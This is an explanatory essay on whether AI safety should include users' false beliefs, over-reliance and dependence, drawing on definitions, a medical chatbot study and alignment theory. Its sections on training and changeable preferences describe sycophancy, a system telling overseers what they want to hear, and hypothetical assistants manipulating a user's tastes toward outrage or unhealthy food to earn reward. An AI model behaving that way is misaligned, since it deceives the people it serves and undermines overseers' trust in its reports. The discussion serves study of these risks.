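# Whether AI safety should cover how users form beliefs and come to rely on AI systems

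## The question and the terms it turns on

AI safety is the work of preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. Most of that work has dealt with the systems themselves: whether they follow instructions, whether they give out dangerous information, and whether people could keep control of far more capable ones. Some researchers argue that it should also deal with users, who form beliefs from a system's answers, often stop checking them, and may in time lose the habit of working things out alone, or the ability to. On this view, a system can be accurate, follow instructions and produce no harmful output, and still be unsafe. Critics reply that these effects on users, where they are real, belong to other fields.

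Suppose a person with a sudden, severe headache describes it to a chatbot, and within seconds a clear and sympathetic reply says that it is probably a migraine and suggests lying down in a dark room. The person believes the reply and lies down without checking it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from an experiment with LLMs, or large language models, the kind of system behind a chatbot. In the experiment, 1,298 people in the UK worked through written medical scenarios as though at home. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other received the correct advice, to seek emergency care. The two conversations are a useful example for this question, although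 the participants were only playing a part and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now.

If a real patient followed the bad advice and reached hospital a day late, few people would deny that an AI system had contributed to harm. The person who got the good advice is a harder case. Suppose that person believed the reply for the same reasons, its speed and confident tone, and checked it just as little, but came to no harm. If safety concerns only the harm that outputs cause, this second case is not a safety failure. If safety also concerns how people come to trust outputs, the second case matters too, because both users trusted the system in the same way and the second was lucky that the advice was good.

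Consultations of this kind are common. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Sixteen per cent had used it to help decide whether to seek medical care. Among those who had asked about their physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Checking with a provider can be expensive, and 19% of the people who used AI for health named that cost as a major reason. An Associated Press report carried by PBS (2026) describes a woman in Texas who asks ChatGPT about symptoms from her weight-loss injections instead of calling her doctor. A later KFF poll found that most users of social media and AI felt confident they could tell true information from false, and that few took steps to check what they read.

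Health is one of many uses. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July, according to a report by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. The two figures cannot be added together because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both products.

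### Safety, alignment and reliability

The dispute is over which harms AI safety covers, which the definition at the head of this section leaves open. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define the field broadly, as including a research project if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Other definitions add requirements. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) describes the goal as systems that operate reliably and in accordance with human intent and values, which makes reliability and alignment parts of safety.

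Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers, its users or humanity at large intend or value. These parties can want different things, and one person's wishes can conflict. A company may want a chatbot that people come back to every day. The person with the headache wants reassurance tonight but, on reflection, would much rather have the ambulance. A system that faithfully serves one of these wishes can fail another, so we learn little from hearing that a system is aligned unless we also know what it is aligned with.

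Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct output or performs its specified function. The opposite replies to the two haemorrhage messages clearly fail this standard. But a system's reliability when researchers test it alone can differ greatly from the results people get with it. When Bean and colleagues gave models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home, did better. Some of the gap came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out some of the necessary information.

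### False belief, over-reliance and dependence

People who discuss chatbots and their users often conflate false beliefs, over-reliance on a particular answer, and lasting dependence, but each can occur without the others.

A false belief is a state of one person's mind at one time. It may come from a chatbot's error or from a correct answer that the person misunderstood, and it may never matter to anyone.

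Over-reliance means accepting or acting on AI output when it is wrong, or when the user has no good ground to trust it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour and therefore different from trust, which is an attitude. Their example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with security holes despite having the expertise to do otherwise. People also rely on AI to save time or effort, so they can over-rely on an answer that they half suspect is wrong.

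Dependence is a pattern over months or years. Ibrahim and colleagues define overdependence as the habit of substituting a system's output for one's own judgment and learning. They note that overdependence and over-reliance can reinforce each other or arise separately. A person could depend heavily on a system that is always right without ever over-relying on it, in the sense of accepting an error. That person would still risk deskilling, the loss of an ability through handing the task to a machine.

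Two related terms concern belief more than behaviour. Epistemic dependence means believing something on another's word without being able to check the grounds oneself, as nearly everyone does with their doctor. Belief offloading goes further. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) use the term for cases where an AI system does the work of forming and maintaining a person's belief, beyond supplying facts.

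### Measuring over-reliance: an example

Researchers can measure over-reliance, as a hypothetical example shows. An AI system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user reads each answer and accepts or rejects it.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| AI is wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, here 15/20, or 75%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right answers that the user rejects, here 4/80, or 5%. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The user did this 76 + 5 = 81 times.

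The overall acceptance rate, 91%, does not show how often the user makes each kind of error. It averages the user's acceptance rates for right answers (95%) and wrong ones (75%), weighted by how common each is: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%. Since four in five answers are right, it mostly reflects how the user treats right answers. Users with very different error rates could have the same overall rate. Someone who accepted all 80 right answers and 11 of the 20 wrong ones would have 55% over-reliance and no under-reliance, while someone who accepted 71 right answers and all 20 wrong ones would have 100% over-reliance.

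A person who accepted every answer without reading it would have made the correct choice 80 times. By scrutinizing the answers, this user made it 81 times, catching five errors but rejecting four good answers. Calibration is the match between how much someone trusts a source and how often it is right. A user may be well calibrated, knowing that the system is right about 80% of the time, and still have little idea which answers are wrong.

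The participants in the medical experiment had much the same trouble. Bean and colleagues report that the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, so their own selection improved only slightly on the chatbots' suggestions. Participants also under-relied on the chatbots. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many participants left it off their lists.

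The 75% is a limited measure. It counts only answers that turned out to be wrong, so it misses the other half of the definition, acceptance without good grounds. The user may also have accepted many of the 76 right answers without good grounds. Calculating the figure also requires knowing the correct answers. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people now consult chatbots about life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgments, where there is no agreed standard of correctness and over-reliance is harder to detect. Nor does the 75% measure dependence. To measure that, a researcher would have to take the system away and compare how the user handles new questions with how the same person, or a similar one, did before.

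### Training on human ratings and sycophancy

Wrong answers may be easy to accept partly because of how developers train chatbots. They first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. People then compare replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use such ratings because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain, people find it easier to judge whether a reply is what they want than to write a good one themselves. In the classic version of the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers next fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. They fit it so that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is close to 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a large gap means near certainty. Finally,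 they adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn higher scores. These scores measure approval, which is an imperfect stand-in for truth. If raters even slightly favour replies that share their opinion, praise their work or sound sure, the reward model learns to score such replies higher, and the last step trains the chatbot to produce more of them. The result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

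Developers can counter sycophancy by telling raters to mark down flattery, or by hiring raters who know the subject and check the facts. Where sycophancy persists, it directly affects reliance, because users have least reason to question a reply that confirms what they already thought. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which agreeable answers strengthen existing beliefs and discourage critical evaluation.

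### The main answers

On the broadest view, AI safety covers all harms from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend this view as the Safety Conception, under which bias and loss of privacy belong to the field along with large-scale terrorism. One classification of harms that they cite includes autonomy harms, which arise when users become overly reliant on models. Even this conception excludes work with aims other than reducing harm, such as research on how AI could help people flourish, so anyone who adopts it must still show that over-reliance or dependence harms somebody. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, think that it does, and call over-reliance "a safety problem, not a UX problem" (UX, or user experience, is the design of how a product looks and behaves). They worry about a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they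 have independent grounds to rely on it, which may become apparent only when something important goes wrong.

A narrower definition of AI safety covers only severe or physical harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* cites one such definition, the prevention of "unintentional harm to life or critical systems", though the paper's own account also includes psychological harm. The cited definition would cover a missed brain haemorrhage but not a mistaken belief about the causes of the First World War.

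An even narrower view is that AI safety is about catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject this view but find it in the mission statements and introductory texts of many safety researchers. On this view, users' beliefs are a safety concern only if they could contribute to a catastrophe, for example if the people overseeing a powerful system trusted it too much.

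Others may agree that the problem is real but assign it to another field. If it belongs to design, the remedy is a better interface, a position Kasneci and Kasneci attack with their slogan. If it belongs to ethics, it joins fairness and transparency, which have their own research community. One could also treat it as a public health problem, like gambling or diet, where officials monitor a whole population and issue guidance.

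The scope of AI safety can also be defined by method. Some researchers treat AI safety as a branch of safety science, the engineering discipline that reduces the risk of harm from systems such as aircraft and power plants to an acceptable level. Over-reliance on AI would then count as a safety problem if the discipline's tools, such as listing hazards and estimating how likely each one is, can be usefully applied to it.

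Opponents of the wider answers worry about concept creep and epistemic paternalism. Concept creep is the gradual widening of a harm-related concept to include milder cases or new kinds of case, which they think may be happening to "safety". Epistemic paternalism is interfering with how people inquire, without their consent, to improve their beliefs. Opponents fear that a company with a duty to keep its users' beliefs safe could use that duty to justify such interference.

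A narrower definition of AI safety can still include risks to human autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that world leaders commissioned at a 2023 summit, limited its scope to risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. That excluded bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had addressed. But the 2026 edition has a section on risks to human autonomy, alongside sections on biological weapons and loss of control.

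## Arguments from what the word safety means

Several philosophers and engineers have tried to settle the scope of AI safety by asking what "safety" means or ought to mean. Such arguments can show that a definition leaves out research that everyone counts as AI safety, or that two people who seem to disagree are using the word in different senses. They can also show whether a finding that users often accept wrong answers or lose skills would count as a finding about safety, but not whether the finding is true.

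### Choosing a concept for its usefulness

On Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception, AI safety includes all research that aims to reduce harm from AI. They do not claim that people already use the term this way. They think many researchers would accept the definition if asked, but would go on talking as though the field dealt only with future catastrophes. Philosophers distinguish the manifest concept, which people take themselves to be using, from the operative concept, which guides how they apply the word in practice. When the two conflict, a survey of usage will not show which to keep, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini turn to conceptual engineering, a method in which philosophers ask which concept would best serve the purposes people have for it.

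They say the concept of AI safety should explain what makes the field's standard research programmes parts of a single field, and should help to reduce harm from AI. A definition can help reduce harm because the boundaries of a field affect what researchers read, which projects get money, and which experts politicians consult.

On the first purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the catastrophe-only view leaves out too much. Most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods apply to small harms as readily as to large ones. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such things. A definition of the field that includes the bomb-making instructions but excludes the hate speech hides their common cause.

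The safety-engineering view has a different gap. If AI safety means applying engineering methods to AI, it excludes philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, and it excludes proposals to license large models. AI safety researchers have long treated both as part of their field.

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. One ranks projects by how much harm they would prevent, whatever the kind. Another considers only future catastrophes, and a third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The second and third communities would pass over some projects that prevent more harm than the ones they choose. The catastrophe-only community would also reward framing, because if two teams ran similar experiments on a present-day model, it would count only the team that mentioned future systems as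 doing "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini also respond to the worry that a wide definition would leave too few resources for work on catastrophes. They reply that such work would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if it prevented the most harm.

This second argument is weaker than it looks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini nearly guarantee that the first community does best, because they describe it as ranking projects well and the other two as ranking them at a disadvantage. Real communities rank projects badly, and one with a narrow scope might know its subject better. The Safety Conception also determines only which projects belong to the field, so a community could adopt it and still spend nearly all its resources on catastrophic risks.

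The argument from common causes is stronger, and it applies to users' beliefs. Training on human ratings can make a chatbot flatter its users, and it might also teach a more capable system to tell its overseers what they want to hear. Research on the first problem may well help researchers understand the second, so even someone who cares mainly about catastrophe has a reason to keep both in one field.

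### The safety-science baseline

Engineers defined safety long before chatbots existed. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the dominant definition, under which a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Engineers can rarely remove a risk altogether, so someone has to judge how much is acceptable, and the acceptable level varies between industries. International standards for electronic systems and for cars are based on this definition.

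Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, adapts the definition of safety to AI as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Because it refers to use, the definition covers how people and organisations interact with the system. Habli's account of context includes doctors' ability to detect bias in an AI diagnosis and an organisation's over-reliance on technology to make up for staff shortages. AI can also cause harm indirectly, as when software advises a clinician who makes the final decision. An injury can therefore count as harm caused by the use of AI even when the system's output led to it through someone's false belief.

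The definition is also based on risk, so it applies before anyone gets hurt. A safety engineer would want to know about both headache patients in the earlier example, including the one who was lucky that the advice was good. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, proposes an AI version of aviation's confidential database of near misses, which might include cases like the lucky patient's. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and AI researcher, wants AI safety to become the newest branch of systems safety, alongside aviation and pharmaceuticals, with specialists in human–computer interaction among its recognised experts. An engineering view can evidently cover a broad range of harms even if, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain, it is narrow about methods.

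Fearnley and Habli report that safety assessments have traditionally concentrated on death, bodily injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues observe in *Risk of What?* (2025) that when engineers study mental overload, for example in pilots facing crowded cockpit displays, they often do so because an overloaded pilot may crash. A pilot's false belief about the altitude matters for the same reason. On this view, being wrong or losing the habit of checking is a hazard, meaning a possible source of harm, but not a harm in itself.

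The traditional engineering meaning of safety has also changed over time, so anyone who appeals to it has to specify which decade's meaning they intend. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a guide for writers of safety standards. Its 1990 edition described harm as physical injury or damage to health or property, and did not mention the environment. A later edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), added provisions on vulnerable consumers. According to a note in BSI's *Safety aspects*, the British listing of the same guide, safety aspects can apply to long-term health consequences.

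### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli use the safety-science definition to measure how far the meaning of "safety" has shifted in discussions of AI. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who introduced it in 2016 with examples such as trauma and bullying. Vertical creep extends a concept to milder cases. Bullying once meant intentional, repeated aggression by a more powerful child, and later came to include one-off or unintentional acts. Horizontal creep extends a concept to new kinds of cases, as when people began to speak of bullying among adults at work or online.

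Fearnley and Habli find both kinds of creep in AI safety. Horizontal creep has brought in existential risk and systemic injustices, such as biased hiring software and damage to democratic institutions. Including existential risk here may surprise people who regard extinction as the field's original subject. The classification is also open to question, since extinction is plainly damage to human health. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk, as researchers discuss it, also covers the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value, which traditional safety work such as bridge inspection never had to assess.

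The vertical kind has lowered the threshold for what counts as harm to health, which now includes effects on mood and general mental well-being. Fearnley and Habli put over-dependence on chatbots and addictive use in this category, and say in a note that they don't mean to trivialise these effects by calling them less severe.

They argue that the widening helps developers and regulators understand how risks interact, because it makes them look at more kinds of harm. They also say it may improve safety cases, the structured arguments a company uses to show that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When everyone assumed that harm meant physical injury, a company didn't need to say so. Now it has to say which harms it has considered, how it has reduced them, and for whom.

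The drawbacks they list include factional quarrels among researchers, an overloaded discipline, and unclear boundaries between AI safety, ethics and governance. Unclear boundaries make it harder to say who is responsible for what, and can help a company present ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the widening is progress or regress, which fits their evidence. The fact that a concept has grown does not show whether it should have, because a concept may grow through carelessness or because people have noticed a harm they used to ignore. A critic who objects that counting over-reliance as a safety issue is concept creep still has to show that the change was a mistake.

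### Admitting psychological harm and leaving out systemic harm

*Risk of What?*, a draft by Fearnley, Habli and eight colleagues, proposes that AI safety should cover physical and psychological harm and leave systemic harm to the wider field of ethical AI.

The case for psychological harm rests partly on precedent. Social media companies long worked under rules designed for static websites, and evidence of depression, addiction and disordered eating among users led governments to rethink those rules. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 describes harm as "physical or psychological". Fearnley and colleagues also argue that psychologists now have good enough tools to measure such harms, and safety engineers could use them. They set the threshold for psychological harm low, at emotional or mental suffering or distress, so even frustration counts. A system is unsafe only if the risk of harm is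 unacceptable, so a chatbot that frustrates its users is not necessarily unsafe.

Fearnley and colleagues object to including systemic harm in AI safety mainly on practical grounds. Systemic harms are hard to fit into a risk assessment because they develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, and because testers cannot detect them by examining a model's outputs. They also worry that a discipline asked to prevent every undesirable outcome would no longer be clearly defined.

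One of their own tools, the bow-tie diagram, helps show where the difficulty lies. The analyst writes an undesired event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then adds measures that could block the causes or reduce the consequences. They draw one for toxic chatbot output, but the method would also work for the headache. The event in the middle would be a patient accepting dangerous advice. Causes might include the chatbot's confident tone and details missing from the patient's message, and the consequences range from a delayed diagnosis to death. A developer could block one cause by making the chatbot ask whether the headache came on suddenly. The chatbot could also tell every patient which symptoms require an ambulance, which would limit the damage from bad advice.

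If a population slowly loses its judgment by relying on an AI system, it is hard to identify an event that led to the harm, because there may be no single moment when something goes wrong. Each decision to rely on the system may be sensible on its own.

The proposal therefore handles dependence awkwardly. Fearnley and colleagues list "cognitive atrophy" among the psychological harms that safety assessments should identify. But their definition requires distress, and a person whose judgment is fading may feel none. They say the definition allows for cognitive as well as emotional harm, but do not explain how a painless decline would meet it. Elsewhere they give the erosion of mental autonomy as an example of systemic harm. The same decline could thus count as a safety issue when found in one person but not when found across a large population.

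The practical objection also depends on the current tools. When a method can't assess a harm, there is good reason not to give that job to the people who use the method today, but the harm may still be a matter of safety. Fearnley and colleagues themselves recall that safety engineers once had to work with outside specialists to include environmental damage in their assessments, and that they succeeded. Epidemiologists, who already study slow harms across populations, could perhaps help in the same way.

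### How the term has shifted

Some people object to a wider definition because they believe that "AI safety" had a clear original meaning. The term's history gives limited support to this belief. Krueger, an AI professor who initiated the Statement on AI Risk, is part of the community concerned with human extinction. In Krueger's account, that community adopted the term around 2015, partly to gain respectability by grouping its concern with more ordinary problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. The influential 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* fits this account. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini note, it described its subject as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of real-world systems.

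The broader name attracted researchers with no particular interest in extinction, and those who were interested in it began to look for another term, such as "existential safety" or "alignment". According to Krueger in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, people invented "alignment" to refer to the problem of building an AI system that one could safely trust not to act against one's interests. That word's meaning has drifted too. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* favours "alignment" but complains of the drift and says the word may need replacing. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Krueger recalls a researcher who recently claimed to work on alignment and not on "that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

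Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave the journalist Reed Albergotti a different account. She said that academics and the trust-and-safety teams of technology companies first defined the subject, always broadly, and that the British government narrowed it in 2023 when it announced its AI Safety Institute. Albergotti's own recollection is closer to Krueger's. For most of the preceding decade, he recalled, a small group used "AI safety" to mean catastrophic risks, while people who studied bias or surveillance thought of themselves as working in other fields.

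Both histories can be true, since they describe different communities. Neither gives "AI safety" an original meaning that everyone shared, so appealing to one will persuade only people who already belong to the community that used it. Krueger's account also shows that a broad name can have drawbacks as well as benefits. Opponents came to associate "AI safety" with left-wing politics and used the association to dismiss concerns about both unemployment and extinction, which led some organisations to speak of "AI security" instead. Britain's AI Safety Institute is now called the AI Security Institute.

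### The complaint about dilution

Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, anticipated this political trouble. The article complains that AI safety has become an umbrella term for nearly every drawback of automation. It compares this to asking the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency that protects workers from physical harm, to also prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. Albergotti argues that no organisation could do all of this well. The broad definition would also draw people who guard against bioweapons into fights over whether image generators show enough ethnic diversity.

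The comparison is a good argument for dividing up the work, but it does not show that the divided tasks differ in kind. Many countries have separate bodies for air and rail safety, and nobody concludes that one of them is not about safety. Workplace safety is also broader than Albergotti suggests. ISO 45001, an international standard for occupational health and safety, defines injury and ill health as an "adverse effect on the physical, mental or cognitive condition of a person", as reproduced by the European Union Agency for Railways in *Injury and ill health*. An employer whose software wore down the staff's ability to think would seem to have a problem under that standard, though one whose staff merely picked up a mistaken belief would not. However, ISO 45001 is a standard for managing organisations and does not set OSHA's remit, so it only partly answers the comparison.

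Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with existential risk, told Albergotti, "It's better to just be more precise about the concerns that you have." He said people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about extinction from AI, likewise wants separate names for preventing extinction and for making bank loans fair, because the two problems call for different thinking.

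This is sound advice, and people who study over-reliance can follow it by calling their subject over-reliance. But it doesn't settle whether AI safety should cover that subject, because the parts of a field can have precise names while the whole field has a shared one. The 1990 ISO/IEC guide gives similar advice when it recommends replacing "safety", where possible, with a word for the objective, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet". The new name doesn't change why factories use the helmet, and the recommendation itself appears in a guide to safety.

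Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. John Tasioulas, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained in *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (University of Oxford, 2023) that it stretched safety to include human rights and the UN's development goals, "pretty much all values under the sun". *The UK AI Safety Summit* (Science in Parliament, 2024) reports a sharper version of this criticism, that the Declaration is "a highly unstructured list of concerns". But Tasioulas also hoped that the stretching was an admission that the focus on existential risk had been "unduly restrictive". His complaint is therefore less about the list's breadth than its lack of order. On the same Oxford page, Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected that the summit had defined safety too narrowly.

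Wang (2024) offers a reply to Tasioulas in *Contesting AI Safety*, finding some value in the vagueness. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that communities with different aims can share without agreeing on exactly what it is. A loose common term lets civil-rights lawyers and biosecurity experts work on one executive order. But someone who has to decide whether to release a product needs to know which standard applies. In Wang's own example, a California bill of 2024 dealt mainly with mass casualties and huge financial losses, while the White House Blueprint also dealt with discrimination, so a model could be safe by either standard and unsafe by the other.

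None of these critics was writing about users who over-rely on chatbots. Albergotti's main examples are bias and diversity, and Tasioulas's are rights and development goals. Harm to a patient who stays at home with a brain haemorrhage because of a chatbot's advice is much closer to the traditional core meaning of safety than any of these. Their complaint is stronger against including a general decline in judgment, which is diffuse, hard to measure and politically contentious.

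### Three test cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same cases. In the first case, a person gets a mistaken idea from a chatbot about what started the First World War, and never acts on it. In the second, a patient mistakes a haemorrhage for a migraine, stays at home and suffers brain damage. In the third, people across a country spend ten years asking chatbots before they think, and become worse at judging claims for themselves. The chatbots' answers are good, and nobody has been injured so far.

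*AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes to "individuals, environments, or institutions", and "institutions" could include courts, schools or elections.

| Definition | Harmless false belief | False belief that leads to injury | Slow loss of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk only | No | No, unless repeated on a vast scale | Only if it could contribute to a catastrophe |
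| Safety-science baseline | No | Yes, if the risk was unacceptable | Only as a hazard, if it makes injury or damage more likely |
| Baseline plus psychological harm | No, unless it causes distress | Yes, if the risk was unacceptable | Perhaps for each person's decline, but not for the effect on society |
| Unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions | No | Yes | Yes, if it harms people or weakens institutions |
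| All harm from AI (the Safety Conception) | No | Yes, for work that aims to prevent it | Yes, for work that aims to prevent it, if the loss is a harm |

The Safety Conception in the last row sorts research projects by their aims, whereas the engineering definitions in the other rows describe systems and their risks.

None of the definitions covers a harmless false belief in itself, so they don't support the fear that a broad notion of safety would make safety teams responsible for every historical error. Such a belief may still be evidence of a risk. If a person accepted it because a chatbot sounded confident, the same habit could be dangerous when they ask about a headache.

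Every definition except the catastrophe-only one covers the injury, so anyone who accepts one of the others must accept that over-reliance can be a safety matter, at least where it can get people hurt. To exclude it, a critic would have to defend the catastrophe-only definition or argue that the patient's decision to believe the chatbot breaks the causal chain. Habli's account of indirect causation makes the second argument difficult for anyone who starts from safety science.

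Under the baseline definition, the loss of judgment matters only for its consequences, such as more accidents when the chatbots fail. The two widest definitions can include it for its own sake, but only if becoming a worse judge of things itself harms the people concerned.

### What definitions cannot settle

Whether dependence is harmful is a separate question from what "safety" means. In a footnote, Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that work in AI safety usually assumes that the outcome in question is harmful and that researchers could in principle measure whether it has occurred. Work that challenges either assumption often falls outside the field as they define it. Both assumptions are open to challenge when the outcome is dependence. People gave up mental arithmetic when calculators arrived, and many would say that losing the skill did them no harm. Others think that judgment differs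 from arithmetic because people need it to decide what to hand over.

Definitions also leave open how much risk is acceptable and who should decide. Habli calls acceptability a social rather than technical notion, and wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision. This is difficult when the risk concerns beliefs, because the people affected may disagree about which beliefs are false. The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* describes a related worry that the theme of "safety" would make regulation look like a set of technical problems for experts in industry and government, though it found that this worry proved somewhat misplaced.

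Classifying a problem as part of AI safety does not determine how much effort or money it deserves, or bind companies and governments that use their own definitions. Habli treats discrimination and threats to democracy as significant "regardless of whether they fall within the scope of AI safety", and one could say the same of a decline in people's judgment. The label would still have practical effects, because it influences which researchers receive attention. But it would not show whether judgment was declining or how bad the decline would be.

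## Whether alignment already covers users' beliefs

Some people think AI safety doesn't need to be extended to cover users' beliefs, because alignment already covers them. They argue that an aligned system does what people want, and nobody wants a system to deceive them or make itself impossible to give up. If they are right, anyone who works on alignment is already working on over-reliance and dependence. Whether they are right depends largely on what the system is aligned with.

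In a hypothetical case, a newly promoted manager asks an AI assistant to draft every awkward message, such as turning down a request for a pay rise or telling a colleague that a report isn't good enough. The assistant does only what the manager asks. Its drafts are accurate and tactful, and the manager reads each one before sending it. Two years later, the manager cannot handle such a conversation without the assistant.

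### What a system is aligned with

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things designers could align a system with. The system could follow a person's instructions, or the intentions behind them. It could serve the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, or those the person would have if rational and well informed. It could promote the person's interests, meaning what is objectively best for them. Or it could do what the individual or society defines as what it morally ought to do.

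The manager's assistant followed its instructions perfectly. Gabriel's main worry about instructions is that an AI will take them too literally, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Aligning with intentions is meant to prevent that, but the assistant also did what the manager intended, which was to send a good message. The manager may also have had an unspoken intention to become good at the job, which a perceptive assistant would have picked up. But many people never form any intention about which skills they want to keep, so the assistant has nothing to pick up. Following instructions doesn't rule out false beliefs either, since a user can ask for reassurance and get it.

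Present preferences are a worse guide to whether the assistant is serving the manager well. The manager's behaviour shows a clear preference for having the drafts written. Gabriel points out that people prefer things that harm them because they don't foresee the effect, are addicted, or heavily discount the future. Any of these could lead to dependence. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less. Similarly, a manager who has lost confidence may sincerely prefer never to write an awkward message again. If the assistant is judged by the manager's behaviour, it will seem to be doing better as the manager becomes more dependent.

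According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), efforts to align language models rely heavily on preferences in practice. Philosophical work has moved away from preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence of what someone values but should not be the target of alignment.

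Aligning with a person's considered interests is more promising. If the manager had known at the start what two years of drafts would do, they might have asked for coaching instead, or they might have thought the result acceptable, as many drivers do when they stop learning routes. Gabriel notes that good information and sound reasoning are compatible with almost any goal, including a self-destructive one, so aligning with informed preferences does not guarantee that a system will protect the user. Aligning with objective interests comes closer. Gabriel argues that a system aligned this way would not assist in self-harm, and counts education, autonomy and a sense of self-worth among the usual components of well-being.

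A system aligned with people's interests would therefore avoid harmful dependence almost by definition, but its designers would still have to find out when dependence is harmful. They could not learn this by checking the quality of the drafts. They would also have to decide when the assistant may refuse a request for the user's own benefit. Gabriel thinks people with different moral beliefs should settle such questions through a fair process, since there is no general agreement on any one moral theory.

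### Preferences that the system can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that a person's wishes are fixed and that an AI system only has to discover and serve them. In one of its examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant cannot obey both requests, and it might even have caused her change of mind. If its training rewarded Alice's future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

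Researchers usually model such a system as a Markov decision process. At each step *t*, the world is in a state *s*ₜ, the system takes an action *a*ₜ, and it receives a reward *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁). The system is trained to maximize its expected total reward. A single fixed function *R* represents what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions *R*_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, and let the system's actions change θ as well as the world. The same action can then earn different rewards depending on which θ is used to judge it, and the model doesn't specify which to use. Because θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as tastes, the model also fits a user who rates a chatbot's answers more highly simply because it has gained their trust.

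An invented example shows the difficulty. Someone uses a news assistant for ten days and likes careful, balanced briefings. Providing them is worth 5 points a day, or 50 in total. Alternatively, the assistant can spend the first day getting the user to like outrage, which earns nothing that day, and serve outrage for the other nine. Those nine days are worth 8 points each by the user's new taste, or 72 in total, but only 2 each by the old taste, or 18 in total.

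Which total should an aligned system maximise? The answer depends on whose tastes count, and Carroll and colleagues discuss several candidates.

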